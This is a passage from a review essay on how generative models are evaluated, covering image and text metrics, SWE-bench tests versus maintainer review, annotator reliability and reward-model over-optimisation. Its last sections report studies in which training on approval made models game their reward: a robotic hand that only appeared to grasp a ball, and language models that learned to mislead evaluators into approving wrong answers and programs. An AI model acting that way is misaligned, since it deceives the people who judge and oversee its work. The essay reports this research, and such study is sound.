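The last column of the table is for a metric that Ristori and colleagues propose, the saliency-accuracy score (SAS), which needs no ready-made network. For each generator, they train a small classifier to tell its images from real ones. They then combine the classifier's accuracy $a$ with a measure $s$ of how strongly individual pixels influence its decisions:

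$$\text{SAS} = a + a^{100}(1 - s)$$

A high score means the generator's images are easy to detect. Because of the exponent, the second term matters only when the classifier is almost always right. At an accuracy of 0.99, $a^{100}$ is about 0.37, while at 0.90 it is practically zero.

SAS was the only metric in their comparison with a significant correlation on all four collections, including the faces. But it summarises each image by the median pixel, the best overall of eight options the researchers tried on the same human data. If the mean is used instead, the ImageNet correlation falls from −0.69 to −0.58 and is no longer significant. A fairer test would use new generators and new human judgements.

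Salvy and colleagues used the human data to test their correction for hubs on Clipped Density, a version of the density score that limits the influence of any single image. They used features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The correlation with human error rose from 0.67 to 0.82 on ImageNet and from 0.82 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10. On faces, they too found no significant correlation. All these results depend on judgements of models from 2023 or earlier, each trained on one collection, so they do not show how well the metrics would rank current generators, which produce whatever image a user asks for.

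Metrics did less well at detecting copied images. Stein and colleagues compared generated images with the training data pixel by pixel and found exact copies from most of the CIFAR-10 models, but no clear ones on the larger collections. They then tried three published metrics for copying, and none was reliable. Two gave nearly the same results when they replaced the training images with test images, which the models couldn't have copied, so these metrics were mostly measuring something else. The pixel-by-pixel search shows that a program can find copies, as defenders of metrics argue, but it is laborious and needs tuning for each collection.

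### Summaries and dialogue

For text, much of the evidence concerns single outputs. Böhm and colleagues measured how well metrics agreed with the human ratings of individual summaries that they used to train their reward. Four versions of ROUGE had rank correlations with the average rating of between 0.26 and 0.29, and no metric they tried exceeded 0.33, including two that compare vectors instead of words. The learned reward reached 0.51 on summaries held out of its training.

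If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, these correlations mean that ROUGE-1 would pick the better of two summaries about 60% of the time, and the learned reward about 68%. ROUGE did worst at the top of the scale. Summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as those with lower ratings.

Automatic metrics sometimes disagree with people partly because the reference summaries are poor. Stiennon and colleagues found that the human-written highlights in one collection often left out key points. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which replacing the references for a news collection with summaries by freelance writers improved ROUGE-L's correlation with ratings of accuracy. The review also shows that a metric's good result on one collection is a poor guide to how it will do on another. A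 2013 study of news summaries found that ROUGE-1 agreed with people least and ROUGE-4 most. A 2016 study of summaries of scientific articles found that versions of ROUGE that match longer runs of words did better, particularly ROUGE-3, while a 2017 study found that ROUGE-1 was the best.

A developer might hope that several weak metrics would be strong in combination. Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, tested this on nine datasets with 270,000 scores, covering dialogue, image description, summarisation and translation. In most of these datasets, people had scored the same texts on several criteria, such as readability and faithfulness to the source. The researchers calculated how often two scores put a pair of systems in opposite orders, where 50% would be chance:

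| Scores compared | Average disagreement |
|---|---|
| Two human criteria | 16% |
| Two automatic metrics | 20% |
| A human criterion and an automatic metric | 35% |

Colombo and colleagues found that automatic metrics agreed with one another much better than with people. Newer metrics based on language models ranked systems much as BLEU and ROUGE did, so reporting five metrics adds little to reporting one. They then trained a program to predict one human score from all the metrics. On new data, its predictions rarely had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the human score. Predictions from the other human criteria were much better, and adding the metrics to those criteria brought no real improvement.

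This is surprising, because researchers design human criteria to measure different things and choose metrics for their agreement with people. Colombo and colleagues suggest that good systems tend to be good at everything. Another possible reason is that annotators who like a text give it high marks on every criterion. Part of the agreement between the human criteria would then be a shared error that no metric should reproduce. The study mostly tested metrics that compare a text with a reference by a fixed rule, and left out the strongest translation metrics, which learn from human scores.

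### Translation metrics trained on human scores

COMET, introduced in 2020, is a learned metric. It converts the source sentence, the translation and a reference translation into vectors. A neural network trained on past human ratings then uses these vectors to predict how a person would rate the translation. Google's MetricX adapts a large language model to the same task. Both resemble reward models, except that they usually also take a reference as input.

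The WMT competition tests such metrics against new human judgements. In 2022 Markus Freitag and his fellow organisers compared them with errors marked by professional translators. MetricX put 85% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as the professionals did, COMET 84% and BLEU 71%. The organisers subtitled their report "Stop Using BLEU". In 2025 the organisers examined whether large language models could do better still. They found that these models ranked whole systems well, but that existing metrics that use reference translations did better on single passages, and that no approach was reliable across the full range of languages.

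Translation is probably the task best suited to learned metrics. The source sentence limits what a correct translation can say, and WMT has collected human scores for many years. Few other tasks have either advantage. In dialogue, for instance, two good replies to the same remark may have nothing in common.

### Program tests and code review

Code can be checked by running it, which seems to avoid the problem of whether a metric agrees with people. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model proposes a change to the code and gets credit if the change passes tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own solution.

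The people who maintain a project look for more than that. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large projects. For each task, METR picked one of the AI agent's attempts at random and reviewed it by hand to judge whether the project could accept the change without substantial extra work. The reviewers looked for five kinds of failure: wrong or missing core functionality, too few tests, poor documentation, bad formatting, and other code quality problems. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the agent's code often worked but was not usable as it stood.

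That study covered only eighteen tasks, and its reviewers did not maintain the benchmark's projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge or refuse. According to a summary on the programming site daily.dev, four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests. The share they would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, and they would have refused about half of those that passed.

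Maintainers can be too strict or inconsistent, so METR also had them review human-written changes and used the results as a baseline. Suppose maintainers accept 80% of good human changes and 32% of a model's changes. Dividing 32% by 80% gives the model an adjusted acceptance rate of 40%. After this kind of correction, the models' acceptance rates were still only about half of what their test scores suggested.

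METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, and better instructions might well fix many of the faults. METR also does not claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. If maintainers accepted exactly half of every model's passing changes, the tests would still rank the models correctly, although each model's score would be twice its acceptance rate. Weaker evidence suggests that quality, as maintainers judge it, has improved more slowly than test scores. If so, the tests would also overstate how much newer models have improved on older ones.

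Tests can also be too strict. Baker (2026) notes in *Passing tests are not enough* that on 23 February 2026 OpenAI argued that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a good measure of progress at the frontier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a programmer who solved all 500 correctly could still score only about 84%.

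The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which makes strict tests more misleading. For example, a test may require a function name that the problem never mentions. A correct solution that uses another name fails, but a model trained on the original solution may reproduce the required name and pass.

Lenient tests raise a model's total score and strict tests lower it, so the total can look reasonable even when many individual verdicts are wrong. These errors matter little to someone comparing two models with very different scores, but a great deal to someone who wants to merge code without reading it or train a model on the verdicts.

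### Why agreement depends on the models compared

A simple model accounts for most of these results. Suppose a metric's score for an output is the output's true quality plus a random error and an error shared by all outputs of one model, such as a penalty for a writing style that differs from the references. If a researcher averages the scores of $n$ outputs per model, and the errors are unrelated to quality, the correlation between the metric and true quality is

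$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}}$$

Here $\sigma_q$ is the spread in quality among the things compared, $\sigma_b$ the spread of the errors that a model's outputs share, and $\sigma_e$ the spread of the random errors. Setting $n$ to 1 gives the agreement on single outputs. With invented figures, the formula gives the following:

| Case | $\sigma_q$ | $\sigma_b$ | $\sigma_e$ | $n$ | Correlation |
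|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | 10 | 4 | 30 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Whole models | 10 | 4 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.92 |
| Whole models of similar quality | 2 | 4 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.44 |
| Whole models of different kinds | 10 | 15 | 30 | 1,000 | 0.55 |

Averaging nearly removes the random errors, so agreement is usually higher for whole models than for single outputs. It does not reduce the shared errors. In the third row, the metric is as accurate as before, but the models are now so similar in quality that its errors are larger than the differences between them.

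Automatic metrics agree less with people as a field matures and the bad systems disappear. Oliva and colleagues cite several studies in which agreement weakened among better outputs. Word-overlap metrics could identify poor systems but did not reliably separate medium outputs from good ones, and different versions of ROUGE disagreed more with one another on highly rated summaries. A metric validated on a mixture of good and bad models may therefore be of little use for choosing between two good ones.

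Diffusion models are an example of the last row. FID's errors put a whole family of generators at a disadvantage, and no number of extra images would have corrected that. Something similar can happen with text. In Böhm and colleagues' test of three summarisers on 30 articles, the ROUGE ranking was the exact reverse of the human one:

| Summariser | ROUGE-1 | Human rating (1 to 3) | Average length (tokens) |
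|---|---|---|---|
| ExtAbsRL | 41.5 | 1.66 | 94.5 |
| Refresh | 40.0 | 2.27 | 83.4 |
| NeuralTD, trained on the learned reward | 39.6 | 2.52 | 85.6 |

Böhm and colleagues think ExtAbsRL scored highly on ROUGE because it wrote longer summaries, some of which repeated sentences. They accept the general finding that ROUGE ranks summarisers reliably, and three systems are too few to overturn it. But this comparison shows how a difference in style between models can reverse a ranking even after averaging.

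### Which metrics to use

The evidence supports different choices for different comparisons:

| Comparison | Best-supported metric | Where it is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Image generators trained on the same collection | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features, with a separate score for variety | Faces, and generators unlike those tested in 2023 |
| Translation systems | Metrics trained on human scores, such as COMET and MetricX | Systems of nearly equal quality, and some languages |
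| Summarisers and dialogue systems | None for close comparisons; ROUGE can help to find very poor systems | Good systems, and systems that differ in length or style |
| Coding models | The share of tests passed, after people have checked the tests | Estimates of how much of the code a project could use |

No metric is as well supported for judging single outputs. The best candidates are trained on human judgements of the same task, but Böhm and colleagues' reward would still choose the worse of two summaries about a third of the time. That error rate may be acceptable for discarding the worst examples from a large training set, where a few mistakes do little harm, but not for deciding whether a particular medicine leaflet is safe to print.

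## How reliable human judgement is as a standard

A metric's agreement with human ratings depends on how reliable the ratings are, as well as on the metric. Suppose two annotators' ratings of the same outputs have a correlation of 0.36, and their errors are equally large and unrelated. Even a metric that measured true quality perfectly would then have a correlation of only 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) with either annotator's ratings. Defenders of metrics can therefore blame some of the metrics' poor results on the human ratings. Their more serious complaint is that when annotators share a mistake, a metric that avoids it looks wrong, and a model trained on the annotators' judgements learns it.

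### Agreement beyond chance

To check annotators, researchers usually give the same items to several of them and measure inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage can be misleading. Suppose Ann and Ben look for factual errors in the same 100 summaries:

| | Ben finds an error | Ben finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Ann finds an error | 5 | 5 |
| Ann finds none | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 summaries. But if each had picked 10 summaries at random, they would have agreed on 82 on average, because both would have picked 1 and both would have passed over 81. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

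$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If Ann and Ben had each found errors in half of the summaries and still disagreed on 10, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Kappa is therefore lower when one answer is rare, even if annotators disagree just as often.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators and to rating scales, where a 4 and a 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. For Ann and Ben it is about 0.45. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that makes rare answers matter less, and it gives 0.88 for the same 100 summaries. A reported agreement of 0.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

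None of these formulas measures whether the annotators are right. Two people who believe the same false claim agree perfectly.

### Reasons for low agreement

Annotators may disagree because they work carelessly or because the question is vague. If researchers ask whether a summary is "good", one careful annotator may penalise missing facts and another may penalise clumsy sentences. Disagreement may also reflect a real difference between people, which Kraus and Kroll call signal.

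All three causes can produce the same low alpha, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. They can measure how long annotators spend on each item, or give an annotator the same item twice. A careless annotator will often contradict the earlier answer, while one with unusual tastes will tend to repeat it.

In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), workers who had passed a qualification test looked for factual errors in summaries. Their agreement seems to have depended mostly on which kind of error they were asked about. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.56 for errors that added information missing from the source, but only 0.19 for errors that distorted what the source said. The same people did both tasks, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. A distorted fact is harder to spot because all its parts appear in the article,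 as in a summary that swaps the gunman and the police. Some of the difference could also be because one kind of error was rarer.

### Untrained readers

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested how well untrained people can tell human writing from a machine's. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 780 people each read five passages from stories, news articles or recipes. Some passages were written by people and the rest by one of two OpenAI models, GPT-2 or the much larger GPT-3. Readers identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, against 50% for guessing. With GPT-3, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between readers, was close to 0, which means they agreed about as often as they would by chance.

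The reasons readers gave are more worrying than the second figure, which might only show that GPT-3's passages were too much like the human ones for even an excellent judge to tell apart. In a sample of 150 explanations, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling or style, and 25% concerned content. Some readers took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine. Readers also chose "definitely" human or machine about half the time, although they did no better than chance.

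Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training. Practice on three passages with explained answers worked best. It doubled the share of evaluators' reasons that concerned content, but raised their accuracy only to 55%. Paying closer attention to content therefore helped little, at least after such brief training.

Untrained people also had trouble rating quality. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, collected ratings of short stories written by Reddit users and by GPT-2. English teachers rated the human stories higher, but Mechanical Turk workers who were shown only human stories or only GPT-2 stories gave them similar average ratings.

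The workers' ratings also changed from day to day. Karpinska and colleagues gave the same 200 human-written stories to different workers on three days, with the same strict entry conditions. The average enjoyment rating was 3.37 out of 5 on the first day, 3.73 on the second and 3.42 on the third. Alpha for grammar, which should depend little on taste, was 0.21, −0.03 and 0.18. A researcher who tested two models on different days could mistake a change of workers for a difference between the models.

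Many workers had barely read the stories, which were about 135 words long. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on each story. One worker's median was 13 seconds, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's time. The pay encouraged rushing, since at 20 cents a story, a worker who took 13 seconds on each could earn about \$55 an hour, while one who took two minutes would earn \$6.

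Workers did better when they saw a human story and a generated one side by side, rating the human story higher. The teachers also had trouble with GPT-2's stories, which they took longer over and agreed less about than the human ones.

Both experiments used models that are now obsolete, so their scores don't apply to current ones. But the weaknesses the experiments revealed in readers' judgement probably matter more today, because newer models make fewer of the mistakes in form that untrained readers look for.

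### Crowdworkers and professional translators

The 2020 WMT translation competition ranked systems by human ratings. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in many of the same translations using the MQM scheme. For each of two language pairs, three professionals from a pool of six marked each passage in ten sets of translations, some of which were written by people.

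For Chinese–English, WMT's crowdworkers ranked a human translation last of the nine sets they rated. The professionals ranked it second of ten, behind only the other human translation, and the two rankings were negatively correlated. However, the groups differed in method as well as expertise. The crowdworkers compared each translation with a reference rather than the Chinese source, and they gave an overall rating instead of marking errors.

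Freitag and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, in which crowdworkers and professionals used the same scale from 0 to 6. These are some of the averages for English–German:

| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human paraphrase of a translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

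The crowdworkers' averages all lie within half a point, while the professionals' cover almost two points. Each passage had three professional ratings and one crowdworker rating, but this doesn't explain the professionals' wider spread, because extra ratings make averages steadier. Linguists had produced the paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as much as possible. Crowdworkers rated it below the best machine translation, but professionals rated it well above. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check.

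These results partly support the defenders of metrics. For English–German, the metrics' average rank correlation was 0.44 with WMT's human ratings but 0.64 with the professionals' error scores. Most metrics agreed more closely with the professionals than WMT's ratings did, so studies that tested metrics against such ratings probably underestimated them. But when the comparison included human translations, the metrics' average correlation with the professionals was only 0.12. The metrics could rank machine translations, but they did not give the better human translations higher scores.

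Professionals also differ from one another. Of the six who marked Chinese–English translations, the harshest gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per passage and the most lenient gave 3.50. This did little harm to the ranking because each professional marked all ten versions of the same documents.

Poor evaluation can also lead to false claims of success. In 2018, researchers reported, based on ratings by bilingual crowdworkers, that a Chinese–English system had matched human translators. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) examines how the choice of raters, the use of context and the quality of the references affect such claims. Context matters because people who see one sentence at a time can't notice that a translation gives the same company two different names. The professionals in Freitag and colleagues' study saw whole documents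 and clearly preferred the human translations.

### Confident wording and factual errors

Style can mislead even careful people. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 outputs and another group to rate the same outputs from 1 to 5. They estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that an answer is true.

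Asking about errors separately did not fully solve the problem. As a test, the researchers sometimes showed annotators an answer that the same model had written to a different request. Annotators correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, despite being instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Their poor impression of the answer had apparently influenced how they judged its facts.

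In a second experiment, researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

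Assertiveness also correlated with overall ratings at 0.68. That correlation alone proves little, because good answers may deserve to sound confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, but its main weakness is that the researchers served as the experts and knew which effect they were looking for.

Agreement between annotators would not have revealed this bias. In the first experiment, annotators' agreement on factual errors had an AC1 of 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good. If confident wording misleads most people in the same way, it can raise agreement. A model trained on such judgements might learn to write confidently rather than accurately.

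### Training and supervision

Advocates of human evaluation reply that these problems come from the procedure and have known fixes. Researchers can pay people for their time, show them whole documents, ask about specific errors, and hire experts where the task requires them. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a 2020 study which found that crowdworkers can judge many qualities of a summary, but that experts are needed to judge redundancy and usefulness.

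Stiennon and colleagues show what supervision can achieve with non-expert annotators. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and wrote instructions based on their own disagreements. New annotators did paid practice, sometimes with immediate explanations of the researchers' choices, and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They had to write down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story would miss. Later, 10% to 20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool so the researchers could check agreement. The researchers also held office hours and video calls to discuss difficult cases, and dismissed the weakest annotators.

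On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). The margins of error are too large to show that the two rates differ. Over the whole training set, annotators agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

The improvement over earlier work is clearer after a correction for chance. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators, who chose the best of four summaries, agreed with researchers 46% of the time. If guesses are spread evenly, chance agreement is 25% with four options and 50% with two:

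| | Annotators with researchers | Researchers with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, four options | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, two options | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects, so the tasks were probably similar in difficulty. But the annotators' agreement with the researchers nearly doubled. Closer supervision is the most likely cause, though other things also changed between the projects.

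Combining judgements helps further. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time. Taking the majority choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. A simple model fits these figures. Suppose one summary in each pair is really better, and everyone, researchers included, picks it with the same probability $p$ and makes independent errors. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

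$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.83. A majority of three would then be right 92% of the time and agree with a single researcher 78% of the time, close to the 77% observed. Even a perfect annotator would agree with that researcher only 83% of the time. If the model is correct, agreement of 77% understates how good the combined judgements were.

Under the model, every pair has a right answer. For summaries this may be nearly true, because researchers agreed about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed, and most of their disagreements apparently came from oversights. But discussion can also lead people to agree on a wrong answer.

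### Annotators who use AI

These remedies assume that annotators do the work themselves. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They used the workers' keystrokes and a program that recognises generated text to estimate that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a later experiment, they estimated the share at about 30%, and roughly halved it by asking people not to use such models and making it harder to copy and paste.

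Those workers were writing summaries. Annotators who compare two answers only have to click on one, so they would save less effort by using a chatbot, but cheating is harder to detect. They can paste both answers into a chatbot and click on the one it recommends, which leaves no text to analyse. If many annotators consulted the same chatbot, they would agree more often, and researchers could mistake this for better work. The researchers would also be paying people for the judgements of an AI judge that nobody had tested.

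### Differences between groups

On questions where people's values differ, training annotators to agree replaces their opinions with those of whoever wrote the instructions. Of the 21 annotators who answered a survey by Stiennon and colleagues, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. The annotators' nationalities may matter little for judging whether a summary is accurate, but more for deciding how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

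*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains judgements from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described themselves and their values, then talked with 21 language models, often about controversial subjects. At the start of each conversation, they rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Nearly everyone agreed that a model should be factual, but participants disagreed about whether it should reflect their values. They rated the importance of this at 54 on average on a 100-point scale, with answers spread widely on both sides. The ranking of the models also varied by region. One model placed seven positions below its overall rank among participants in Asia, and another placed seven above in Africa. Some of this variation could be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people were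 very noisy. It could also reflect differences in what people asked, although opinions differed even among people who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, the whole population was less satisfied than when a representative sample of 100 Americans chose. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the population was slightly higher than with the representative sample, but non-white Americans were worse off, which a developer who looked only at the average would have missed.

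An average can hide disagreement in another way. Suppose 100 people in two groups rate three models out of 100:

| Model | Rating by group 1 (60 people) | Rating by group 2 (40 people) | Average rating | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 62 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 90 | 48 | 40 |

B has the highest average rating but is nobody's first choice, while the most common first choice is A, which group 2 dislikes. More ratings would not settle which model is best, because that depends on how much weight to give people who strongly dislike the winner.

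In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when shown with three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone. However, random choice would give 25%, and someone's second choice may be nearly as good as their first, so the result doesn't mean that most people disliked the most popular model.

Developers can adapt models to their users instead of applying a single standard. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the PRISM data for experiments on this, and notes that few other datasets link people's detailed profiles to their judgements. Recruiting more varied annotators is not enough if the answers they compare are alike. In 2025, Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues reported that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied more than the answers of 21 leading models. An annotator may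 therefore have to choose between two answers that express the same values, even if the annotator doesn't share them.

### Work that annotators cannot check

Better procedures help only if someone can recognise the fault. Suppose a medicine leaflet contains a subtle error in a dose, and each annotator has a 40% chance of noticing it. A majority vote of three annotators will catch the error 35% of the time, and a vote of eleven only 25% of the time, because adding annotators makes the more common judgement more likely to win. In the model that fitted the Reddit comparisons, voting helped because each annotator was usually right.

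It would be better to investigate every error that any annotator marks. Three annotators would then catch the wrong dose 78% of the time. But if each also wrongly marked 10% of sound leaflets, together they would wrongly mark about 27%, and someone would have to check which errors were real. For a leaflet, a pharmacist with the prescription can do that.

Even experts may have no quick way to check a long program or a new scientific argument. GDPval's expert graders took over an hour on average and still often disagreed. Some of this disagreement may reflect legitimate differences in what they value. But an expert who cannot verify a result has to rely partly on how convincing it looks, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did.

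Researchers can measure how often experts miss errors by planting known errors in otherwise sound work. If experts find nine out of ten planted errors, their approval is strong evidence that a document is sound, but it is weak evidence if they find only two. However, researchers can plant only errors they know how to make, and a capable model's own mistakes may be harder to find.

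## What happens when models are optimised for approval

A mistake that annotators overlook does more harm in training than in evaluation, because the model learns to repeat it. Automatic metrics have a similar problem. When researchers trained a summariser on ROUGE alone, its ROUGE score rose and its summaries became hard to read. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Advocates of training on human judgement hope that a reward model will be a more reliable target than ROUGE, because it learns from people's choices.

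### Over-optimisation with a simulated human

Measuring how quality changes under optimisation would require people to judge outputs at many stages of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human judgements, and treated its scores as the true quality of an output. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

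The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas. In both, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the model. The first formula is for picking the best of $n$ samples and the second is for reinforcement learning:

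$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant $a$ reflects how fast true quality improves at first, and $b$ reflects how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data.

Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.1 in the first formula. The gain in true quality is 1.6 at $d = 2$ and peaks at 2.5 at $d = 5$. It falls back to 1.6 at $d = 8$ and to zero at $d = 10$, where the outputs are no better than the original model's. Halving $b$ would move the peak to $d = 10$ and double its height. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they could be optimised further before true quality began to fall.

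These values are only for illustration, because picking the best of $n$ samples gives a KL divergence of only $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Reaching $d = 5$ would take about 200 billion samples per request. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with 60,000, where $d$ is about 3.2. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

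The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually after its peak. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7 and returns to zero when $d$ is about 7.4. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further for each improvement, so the same $d$ represents different amounts of optimisation for the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

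Random error in the proxy explains part of the gap between the two scores. An output can get a high proxy score because it is good or because the proxy happens to overrate it, and selecting for high scores favours both. If true quality and the error follow bell curves of equal width, only half of any gain in the proxy's score is real. But true quality would still rise, so random error of this kind cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every comparison the proxy learned from, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

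### The same test with people

The gold model applied one fixed standard without error, whereas real annotators disagree and make mistakes. The gold model and the proxies were also the same kind of network, so they may have shared faults that a person would notice. Gao and colleagues concede that, for this reason, their results might not carry over to people.

Stiennon and colleagues had already run a smaller test with real annotators. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using different weights for the KL penalty, and asked annotators to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, annotators liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

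Optimising against a reward model therefore eventually makes outputs worse, as optimising for ROUGE does, but the decline comes later and after a larger improvement. The gains before the peak are real, though it is hard to know when to stop because the reward model's score does not show when quality starts to fall.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so there is no proxy score to push too high. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this prevents over-optimisation. They trained models of three sizes on the Reddit comparisons with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. For each combination of size and method, they tried seven values of $\beta$, the setting that controls how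 far the policy may move from the original model.

With all three methods, the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with loose limits often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated almost at once, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO.

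Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. A curve of the best-of-$n$ type fitted about equally well, so the data support the rise and fall more strongly than either formula. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and its preferences may differ from people's, but the human judgements in Stiennon and colleagues' study showed the same pattern on posts from the same site.

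The researchers blame the loss function for over-optimisation, because many policies can satisfy it while giving high probability to poor outputs that nobody compared. Length was one symptom, since the weaker models' preferences followed output length more closely. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### When the judgement itself is wrong

People could see that the over-optimised summaries were bad, so the reward model had predicted their judgement wrongly. Training can also go wrong when the reward model predicts a person's judgement correctly but the person is mistaken. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted approval perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour, because the observers approved of it.

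*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has this effect on language models. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in such reading had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

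The researchers knew the correct verdicts. Several people without a time limit had settled the answers to the questions, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
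|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

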